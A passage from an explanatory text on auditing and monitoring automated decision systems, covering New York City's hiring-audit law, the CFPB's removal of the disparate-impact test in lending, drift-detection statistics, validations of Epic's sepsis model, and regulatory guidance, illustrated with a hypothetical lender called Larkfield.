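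The audit is narrow. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the group's selection rate, or its rate of above-median scores, by the highest rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes the figure. The law also doesn't require anyone to check whether the rejected candidates would have done the job well, so the hospital software would have passed easily.

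Vendors may also pool data from several employers. Suppose two employers use the same tool, each with 200 male and 200 female candidates. The first selects 100 men and 100 women, and the second selects 100 men and 60 women. The second employer's ratio is 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 160 / 200, or 0.8. A candidate who read the published summary could not tell that one of the employers had a serious disparity.

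In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who build auditing software, also see problems with the law's data requirements, coverage of demographic groups and reliance on impact ratios. They have a commercial interest in broader audits, but the examples above support their concerns.

Few employers seem to have published anything. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell from these figures whether the other employers broke the law. An employer may have published nothing because it doesn't use such a tool, because it has decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or because it is ignoring the law. The published reports may be unusually favourable,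 since publishing a low ratio gives rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim.

The city didn't do much better at finding violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and reviewed employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The number of actual violations could be lower, but the agency evidently missed a lot.

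Complaints were unlikely to make up for weak reviews. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often don't know that software has screened them. An employer that illegally sends no notice also makes a complaint less likely. The city agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Mandatory audits may still work. The law lets employers decide whether it applies to them, but a simple change would fix that. Every employer above a certain size could have to declare whether it uses such a tool and explain any exemption it claims, and the city could check a random sample of the declarations. A more useful audit would be harder to write into law, because employers would have to record how the people they hired performed, and they still wouldn't know how those they rejected would have performed.

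### The end of the federal effects test in lending

Audits of outcomes have more force when unjustified disparities are unlawful. That was the official position in US lending for nearly 50 years. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), contained an "effects test". Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the test as a ban on neutral practices that disproportionately harmed protected groups, which lawyers call disparate impact. A lender could defend such a practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful practice could meet the same need.

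The CFPB removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The regulation now states that ECOA doesn't recognise disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal anyway. Even before the rule, the CFPB had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

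The CFPB's argument is about the words of the statute. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* sets it out as follows:

1. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws on age discrimination in employment and on housing.
2. Courts have found language about effects in other statutes, but ECOA contains none, and it doesn't mention disparate impact.
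3. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, relied solely on the legislative history of ECOA's 1976 amendments.

Critics answer that the agency is discarding a settled interpretation. The effects test had been in the regulation since 1977. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* cites decades of consistent support for it from Congress, the courts and regulators, including the CFPB under three previous administrations. It also links the change to an April 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability.

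The textual argument is serious, and a long-standing interpretation can be wrong, but the argument leaves out the test's purpose. A lender that discriminates through a complex model rarely leaves direct evidence of intent, and may not intend to discriminate at all. Larkfield's managers never decided to refuse more good borrowers in group B. If overseers look only for intent, they will find nothing at Larkfield, however large the gap between groups becomes.

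It is also unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes. ECOA still prohibits intentional discrimination, and the new rule leaves in place disparate impact law under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under state laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules.

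The biggest change is for credit unrelated to housing, including credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small-business loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). An American lender that made Larkfield's kind of loan would fall in this category. If it lent only in a state without its own disparate impact law, it could find a gap as large as Larkfield's and face no action from the CFPB. It would have good reason to keep testing if it also lent in Massachusetts, where the attorney general treated Earnest's failure to test as part of the case against that company.

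## Monitoring performance after deployment

Employers in New York City have to repeat their audits every year, but a model can start to fail within a week of an audit. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because populations, treatments and ways of recording data change. Firms monitor performance to catch that date before errors accumulate.

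### What a lender can measure, and when

Larkfield knows an applicant's inputs and score as soon as it scores her, but it has to wait much longer to learn whether the score was accurate.

| When | What Larkfield can compare | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | Inputs and scores with those of an earlier period | Different people are applying, or a data feed has broken |
| Within days | The share of recommendations that staff overrule | The model has begun to make odd recommendations, or staff have stopped checking them |
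| After one to three months | First missed payments with those on earlier loans | More borrowers are in trouble |
| After about a year | Defaults with predictions | The predicted probabilities are wrong |

The measures available soonest, such as how often officers overrule the model, are also the hardest to interpret. If officers normally overrule 4% of refusals and the rate suddenly rises to 9%, the model may be misreading an input. A drop to 1% could mean that the model has improved or that officers have stopped checking, and Larkfield would need to plant errors and see whether officers catch them to tell which.

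A crude measure, such as a count of alerts, can still be useful if it is fast. Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. From three weeks before the first Covid-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained about them.

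The extra alerts showed that something had changed, even without confirmed diagnoses. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and their remaining patients were sicker.

Monitoring depends on good records. For each decision, Larkfield needs to store the inputs as the model received them, the score, the model version, the threshold and what the staff did. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 open-source projects that showed some concern for responsible AI, and found that the developers didn't log measures of fairness. Commercial lenders may do better, but a lender that doesn't store the data can't recover it later.

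### Changes in who is scored

Lenders commonly compare current applicants with earlier ones using the population stability index (PSI). Suppose a lender larger than Larkfield sorts 2,000 applicants a month into three bands by predicted risk. When it built its model, 50% were in the low-risk band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high-risk band. This month the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is

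PSI = Σ (current share − earlier share) × ln(current share / earlier share)

The low-risk band contributes −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) ≈ 0.022, the middle band contributes nothing, and the high-risk band contributes 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.041. The total is about 0.06.

*A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) gives the customary limits. A value below 0.1 counts as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial change. Under these limits, this lender would record no substantial change in a month when its high-risk band grew by half.

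Fixed limits also don't account for the number of applicants. With three bands and 2,000 applicants, chance would push the PSI above 0.003 in only about one month in 20, so the change here is certainly real. A lender with 100 applicants and ten bands would see a PSI above 0.1 in roughly a third of months even if nothing had changed. In the same 2022 paper, a simulated change in applicants that should give a PSI of about 0.25 produced a lower value in 27.5% of the data sets. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the PSI, which lenders can use to test whether chance explains a value.

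A significance test has the opposite problem for a big lender, because it will detect changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes an alternative by Du Pisanie and Visagie. The lender finds the band whose share has changed most in relative terms and compares that change with a limit chosen in advance. The largest change in the example is 50%, which most lenders would want to know about. But a band that grew from 1% to 2% of applicants would show a 100% change, so the lender has to choose its bands carefully.

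None of these measures shows whether the lender's predictions are accurate. The new high-risk applicants may be as risky as the model predicts, in which case the lender refuses more people. Conversely, the PSI would stay at zero if a large local employer closed and the same kinds of people applied but defaulted far more often.

The index is most useful for finding broken data. If a software update starts recording everyone's years in their current job as zero, Larkfield's scores will worsen overnight. By calculating the PSI for each input, Larkfield could find the fault the next morning instead of refusing good borrowers for months.

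### Detecting a rise in defaults

Suppose the larger lender makes 1,000 loans a month and its model predicts that 5% of them will default within a year, but the true rate rises to 7%. At 5%, the lender expects 50 defaults among each month's loans, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations too high, which here means at least 71 defaults. At 7%, the average is only 70, so the lender will miss the change in slightly more than half of months. It also won't have any month's count until a year after it made the loans.

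The monthly rule wastes information because it treats 70 defaults in one month as normal even if there were 69 the month before. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries the excess forward. It works like this:

1. Choose a reference value above the expected count, say 55.
2. For each month's loans, add the number of defaults minus 55 to a running total.
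3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level, say 20.

Here is how the two rules would handle four months of loans at the higher default rate, with invented counts:

| Month in which the loans were made | Defaults | Monthly limit of 71 | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 67 | No alarm | 12 |
| Second | 69 | No alarm | 26, alarm |
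| Third | 66 | No alarm | 37 |
| Fourth | 73 | Alarm | 55 |

The CUSUM doesn't always win by two months. These are the approximate averages, with delays counted from the first affected month of loans and excluding the year's wait for outcomes:

| Rule | Time between false alarms at 5% | Delay if the rate rises to 7% | Delay if the rate rises to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly limit of 71 | 36 years | 2.1 months | 12 months |
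| CUSUM, alarm at 20 | 21 years | 1.9 months | 4.5 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at 10 | 2.5 years | 1.3 months | 2.5 months |

With the alarm at 20, the CUSUM has only a small advantage if the rate rises to 7%, because a change that large nearly reaches the monthly limit anyway. Its advantage is much larger if the rate rises to 6%. It also raises more false alarms, one every two and a half years. A lender with 60 such charts for different products and regions would get about two false alarms a month, and its analysts might well stop investigating them.

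No single alarm level suits every case. *KAISEN* (2026) tried levels of four, six and eight standard deviations in 48 runs with clinical risk models, after deliberately introducing a change, and none caught the change in every run. In some groups of patients the charts missed changes but almost never raised false alarms, and in others it was the reverse. The paper therefore recommends no default, and advises choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance and calibrating the chart on local data. It also warns against aiming for no false alarms, because a hospital would then keep using a failing model while it waited for the alarm.

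The lender also has to update the number of defaults it expects. If it knowingly accepts riskier borrowers and the model predicts a 6% default rate for them, 60 defaults in 1,000 loans are no evidence against the model. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a CUSUM chart for checking outcomes against the predicted probabilities. The chart extends one from 2000 that monitored surgeons' results and took account of how ill their patients had been.

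No chart can shorten the year the lender must wait to see whether a loan defaults. If the default rate rises to 7% in January and February's loans trigger the alarm, the lender will have made about 14,000 loans at the higher default rate by the time the alarm comes, and can expect about 280 more defaults than it predicted. First missed payments give an earlier warning, provided the lender has checked that they predicted defaults in the past.

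### What refused applicants would have done

These charts cover only people who got a loan. If Larkfield's model starts refusing more applicants who would have repaid, the default rate among approved applicants may not change. This is the selective labels problem again, and lenders have several ways to deal with it.

The most reliable method is to approve a random sample of the people the model would refuse. At the repayment rates from its trial month, Larkfield loses an average of €125 on each loan in the band from 20% to 40%, and €500 on each in the band above. If it approved one in ten of its 300 monthly refusals, it would lose about €7,500 a month, a tenth of the €75,000 it earns on the loans it approves normally. Sampling only the lower band would cost €2,500 a month, and after a year Larkfield would know that band's repayment rate to within about six percentage points. But it would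 be lending to some people who can't afford to repay, and a default could hurt them.

Another option, which lenders call reject inference, is to estimate the missing outcomes from those of approved applicants. In its simplest form it requires two assumptions:

1. Refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics.
2. Every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

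*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because the people decision-makers find easiest to refuse never appear in the data. The assumption fails completely at Larkfield if staff follow the model, since nobody the model refuses gets a loan.

If loan officers sometimes overrule the model, Larkfield will have outcomes for a few such applicants, but then the first assumption becomes doubtful. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) discusses the same difficulty in courts. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases him, and the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the records.

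Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, and an officer approves 30 of them because they sent letters that convincingly explained their missed payments. Twenty-seven of the 30 (90%) repay. Reject inference would estimate that 90% of the other 70 would have repaid. If only 60% of those 70 would have repaid, the true rate for all 100 is 69%, and Larkfield could not detect the mistake from its data.

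A more cautious lender can report a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers use unrecorded information, the data may only narrow an algorithm's performance to a range, and that a single figure requires assumptions much like the two above. In the example, between 27 and 97 of the 100 applicants would have repaid. If Larkfield assumes that refused applicants repay between 50% and 90% of the time, the range narrows to between 62 and 90. This range is still wide, but an overseer can see the assumption behind it and dispute it.

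Larkfield could also ask the credit bureau how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. This would give it real outcomes, but only for people another lender approved, and often for loans with a different size or interest rate. Even a small random sample would help Larkfield check how accurate such estimates are.

### When a useful alert looks wrong

Hospitals have a different problem, because doctors act on predictions to prevent the predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of an alert for septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall, the alert looks like a mistake.

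Suppose the software flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and treatment prevents two-thirds of the cases of shock:

| | Doctors ignore the alerts | Doctors treat everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop shock | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who develop shock | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of alerts followed by shock | 60% | 20% |
| Share of shock cases flagged | 75% | 50% |

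The alert has prevented shock in 40 people, yet by both measures it looks much worse than when doctors ignored it. A manager who didn't realise that the results look worse because the alert is working might withdraw it, or retrain it on the new data. Retraining would teach the model that patients like those 40 are at low risk.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. If the alert affects patients only by leading doctors to treat those it flags, then

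corrected share of right alerts = observed share + (cases prevented / all patients) / (flagged patients / all patients)

In the example this is 0.20 + 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.60, the true figure. The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires the hospital to know that treatment prevented 40 cases. To estimate that number, the hospital must compare treated and untreated patients while allowing for every relevant difference between them, and it can't test whether it has missed one.

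A hospital could avoid this difficulty by withholding some alerts at random and seeing what happens to those patients. Ansari and colleagues object that this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the alert, because patients without it may get worse care. Withholding alerts is easier to defend before deployment, when the hospital can run the software silently for everyone. Tracking death rates instead doesn't solve the problem, because they also depend on the season, other changes in care and whether doctors follow the alerts.

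A third option is to look only at untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment hasn't altered. On its own this is misleading, because doctors treat the sickest patients and leave healthier ones untreated. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that a hospital can instead check whether the complication rate changes over time among untreated patients with the same predicted risk, say 30%. This is valid if doctors' decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or if they also depend on unrecorded facts but the resulting bias stays constant.

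The researchers, several of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tried a CUSUM chart of this kind on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic for a version that nobody had updated, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. But the method takes longer to detect a fault at the hospitals that depend on the model most, because doctors who trust a model more leave fewer high-risk patients untreated.

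Good accuracy after deployment can also be misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving it to them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner, and the model distinguishes them from the others at least as well as before.

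Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in the simple setting they analyse, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has had no effect on outcomes. A hospital therefore can't treat stable accuracy as proof that a model helps, or falling accuracy as proof that it has failed. It has to find out what doctors did with the predictions and how their patients fared compared with similar patients whose doctors didn't have the predictions.

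### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model scores every patient every 15 minutes. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals had it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first prominent independent test of Epic's sepsis model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Its main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model got 0.63. Epic's own documents had reported 0.76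 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

With the alert set at a score of 6, which is within the range Epic recommended, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

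The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Doctors had themselves recognised most of the 843 sepsis cases it flagged. Wong and colleagues counted just 183 flagged patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. It added that customers could see the full formula, and that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The last point is fair, since even a few earlier treatments may be worth many false alerts. But the choice of threshold doesn't explain the low AUC, which is measured across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed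 even more cases.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also reported poor results. The model's first version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

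Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Despite this clear improvement, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at thresholds that caught 60% of cases. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get a very different number of alerts. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

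The second version was already sending alerts during that study, which could have made it look better than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert prompts doctors to order both. The first version ran without sending alerts, so any such effect would also have favoured the second version in the comparison. The rate of sepsis diagnoses hadn't changed significantly since the switch, which the researchers found somewhat reassuring.

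Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the second version at Mass General Brigham without showing doctors the scores. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. With the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 among people admitted through the emergency department. Most patients in the study went home without admission and were easy to recognise as low-risk.

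A hospital that monitors a sepsis model has to keep its definition of sepsis fixed and report results for each type of patient. Otherwise the AUC could rise just because more people came to the emergency department with minor injuries. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week and saw no drift, but they had less than six months of data.

### What regulators require

US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers statistical models and conventional machine learning but not generative or agentic AI. It divides validation into three parts, which a lender like Larkfield might apply as follows:

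1. **Conceptual soundness.** Someone examines the design, the data and the assumptions, and asks, for example, why Larkfield predicts default from three facts and whether they are the right ones.
2. **Outcomes analysis.** Analysts compare predictions with what happened, which is how Larkfield would find the band where its model predicted too few defaults.
3. **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff check whether the model still performs as expected as customers, products and the economy change.

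The guidance also expects banks to validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed.

But the guidance isn't binding. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models on the same day (OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026)). A flexible approach makes sense, because a model that sorts marketing letters needs less scrutiny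 than one that refuses loans. Still, a bank that neglects monitoring now faces little risk of regulatory action until the consequences are serious.

The FDA's approach to AI medical devices has developed mostly around software changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan describing the updates it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each time. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have agreed on five guiding principles for such plans.

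These plans cover changes that the manufacturer makes, but they don't ensure that anyone will notice when an unchanged model gets worse because the patients have changed. The FDA encourages manufacturers to monitor performance in real use, but according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, neither the FDA nor the European authorities specify how to detect drift. The FDA also collects reports of harm from devices, but a model that gradually misses more cases may never cause an incident that anyone traces to it.

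Monitoring is patchy. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-approved AI products for health care had plans for surveillance after deployment. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their models after introducing them in 2024, and that most of those didn't check continuously for drift.

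The EU's AI Act will make monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems once the postponed duties take effect. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to pass on relevant information. Banks can meet this part of Article 26 by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

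This division of work suits a hospital that buys its software, because the hospital sees the patients and the vendor understands the model. But the vendor will learn little if the hospital sends it only complaints, so their contract should specify which outcomes the hospital will record and how often it will share them. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for Larkfield, which needs the logs for the comparison but has to wait a year to find out who defaulted.

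If a deployer has reason to believe that a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to inform the provider and the authorities and to stop using the system. Neither article sets the level of error that triggers these duties. The deployer should therefore decide in advance which results would make it stop using the system, who has the authority to switch it off, and how staff will make decisions without it.

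## Combining the methods in one oversight plan

An overseer with a limited budget has to decide which methods to use, in what order, and what to do when one of them finds a problem. A good way to start is to imagine specific faults and ask which method would catch each one.

### Five faults at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield has one of these faults:

1. An applicant earns €3,100 a month and pays €650 of it towards debts. A clerk types €1,300, so her debts appear to take 50% of her income instead of 21%. With one missed payment and three years in her job, her default probability comes out at 21% instead of 13%, and Larkfield refuses her.
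2. The formula gives credit for years in the current job, which acts as a proxy because people in group B tend to have shorter job histories.
3. Larkfield trained its model to predict any late payment, although most late payers catch up within a month and cost it nothing.
4. A rival lender closes, and its customers, who are riskier than their records suggest, apply to Larkfield.
5. Larkfield sells its loans to investors, who pay more for loans with a low predicted default rate. Its managers cut every predicted probability by a fifth, which also lets them approve people whose true probability is as high as 25%.

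| Fault | Explanation | Output check | Audit | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong income | Within days, if the notice states the figure and she reads it | Before the refusal, if staff look at her payslip | Shows how common such errors are, but probably misses hers | Never, because she has no loan to repay |
| Proxy | Names job history but shows no gap between groups | Never, because each file follows the rules | Within weeks, from approvals and repayments by group | Monthly for selection rates, if Larkfield records group membership |
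| Wrong target | Never | Rarely | Within weeks, from training records and the money actually lost | Never, if Larkfield tracks only late payments |
| New applicants | Perhaps, if the usual reasons for refusal change | Unlikely | Only if the audit comes after the change | Within days from a jump in applications, and within three months from first missed payments |
| Understated risk | Never, because the stated reasons stay true | Never, because the facts in each file are right | Within weeks, from earlier model versions and loan results | After a year, when defaults are 25% above predictions |

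Several methods fail together when they share data. The model, its explanation and any second model all take the applicant's income from the field that the clerk filled in, and only the payslip shows a different figure. The third fault is harder to notice because the methods share a definition. The explanation describes why the model predicted late payment, the reviewer applies Larkfield's rules about late payment, and the monitoring chart counts late payments. All three could show excellent results while Larkfield refuses people who would have cost it nothing.

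Adding more checks that rely on the same file achieves little. Suppose 100 refusals are wrong, 40 of them because of false entries in a file that every check uses. Three independent checks that each catch half of the other 60 errors would miss seven or eight of those and all of the 40. A fourth check of this kind would catch about four more errors. Phoning the applicants instead would catch about 24, if it revealed half of the errors that the first three checks missed.

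Methods also fail together when an interested party supplies the evidence. In the fifth fault, Larkfield writes the explanations, keeps the files and counts the defaults. An investor could count missed payments herself from the bank transfers, but a recession would also push defaults above predictions. To check for that, she could compare loans made just before the managers changed the scores with loans made just after. Both sets of borrowers faced the same economy, so if only the later loans did worse than predicted, the score change is the likely cause.

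### The same faults in a hospital

At a hospital that buys a sepsis alert, an output check can correct wrong entries faster than at a lender, because a nurse who doubts a recorded temperature can take it again in a minute. Disadvantages to particular groups are harder to find. If staff record symptoms less fully for patients who don't speak the local language, the alert will come late for them, and doctors may also diagnose sepsis in them less often. An audit that relied on those diagnoses would then miss some of the cases that the alert missed.

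If the vendor trained the alert on billing codes, a hospital that monitors it against the same codes won't notice that they are a poor measure of sepsis. A flu epidemic, by contrast, would show up in the number of alerts within days. The vendor also has an interest in counting every flagged patient with sepsis as a success, even when doctors had already recognised the sepsis. The hospital should count those patients separately, as the Michigan researchers did.

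Monitoring is also less reliable here than at a lender, because treatment can make a useful alert look wrong.

### Letting one method direct the next

Monitoring often shows where something is wrong without showing why. Suppose Larkfield starts taking applications through a price comparison website. Of its first 200 borrowers from the website, 22 miss their first payment, compared with about 12 at the usual rate of 6%. A number that high would occur by chance in about one in 200 such batches. But Larkfield monitors ten groups of borrowers, so it would see a gap like this in at least one group by chance in roughly one in 20 rounds of checks. The result justifies investigating the channel, but not yet closing it.

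The managers guess that the website attracts people whom other lenders have refused. An analyst calculates how much each input contributed to these borrowers' scores, using Larkfield's other recent borrowers as the baseline. The results depend on that choice. Missed payments and debts contribute about the same in both groups, but years in the current job lowers the predicted risk much more for website borrowers. Someone then checks the website's form and finds that it asks for "years of work experience" instead. An applicant with ten years of experience, three of them in her current job, could get a default probability of 13% when it should be 23%.

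This is still only a hypothesis, because people who use the website might have longer careers. An auditor checks the employment contracts of all 200 borrowers, which takes 33 hours at ten minutes each. She finds that 116 overstated their years in the job. Of those, 18 missed their first payment, compared with four of the other 84. The usual rate would have given five missed payments among those 84, so they did not miss payments unusually often, as they should have if the managers' guess were right. A group of 84 is too small to rule out a small effect of the kind the managers suspected, but the form clearly explains most of the problem.

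Larkfield corrects the question and checks 60 new website applications against contracts. If it finds no overstated job histories, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of applications still contain one. First missed payments should return to normal within about three months, and if they don't, Larkfield has missed something in its investigation.

Explanations are useful in this sequence even though they can be unfaithful, because a false lead would have taken Larkfield only 33 hours to check. The sequence can also start with a single error. If an applicant proves that a clerk mistyped her income, Larkfield should next sample that clerk's other files.

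### Matching effort to consequences

A lender can't examine every system this closely, so it has to rank them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for this in November 2026. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the bulletin announcing the framework, says it is meant to help examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence" in ordinary business. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that an executive order gave that name to what federal agencies used to call artificial intelligence.

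The framework includes four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out with examples:

| Tier | Typical system | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own, with high impact and little or no chance of reversal | Real-time credit decisions, autonomous payments |
| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers |
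| 3: Moderate | Supports a reversible decision that a person must approve | Document summaries for credit memos |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and handles no customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools |

A system's tier depends on what could go wrong and how much the system does by itself, not on how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts memos. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier.

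A lender should rank its decisions by how long errors usually go unnoticed as well as by how easily it could reverse them. Larkfield can reverse a refusal in five minutes, but only if someone discovers the mistake. If an applicant needed €1,500 to repair the car she drives to work, she may have lost her job by the time Larkfield corrects the refusal three months later.

Explainability is one of the factors in the ranking. Legal 500 reports that the OCC asks whether the bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for its legal duties, including adverse action notices. An opaque system may therefore be placed in a higher tier, but the framework doesn't forbid it. This is a sensible use of explainability, provided the bank has tested whether the reasons are true. Otherwise, a bank could trace every refusal to a well-worded but false reason and appear to meet the standard.

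If human approval lowers a system's tier, a bank may also be tempted to add an approval button just to save effort. The OCC anticipated this and warned against reducing people's role to "a nominal click". According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, a reviewer needs expertise, information, authority and the capacity to reject or halt what the system does.

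Crowell & Moring suggest that records of approvals and interventions can help banks show that their oversight works. These records are weak evidence on their own, so a bank should add results from tests with planted errors.

### Thresholds, suspension and remedy

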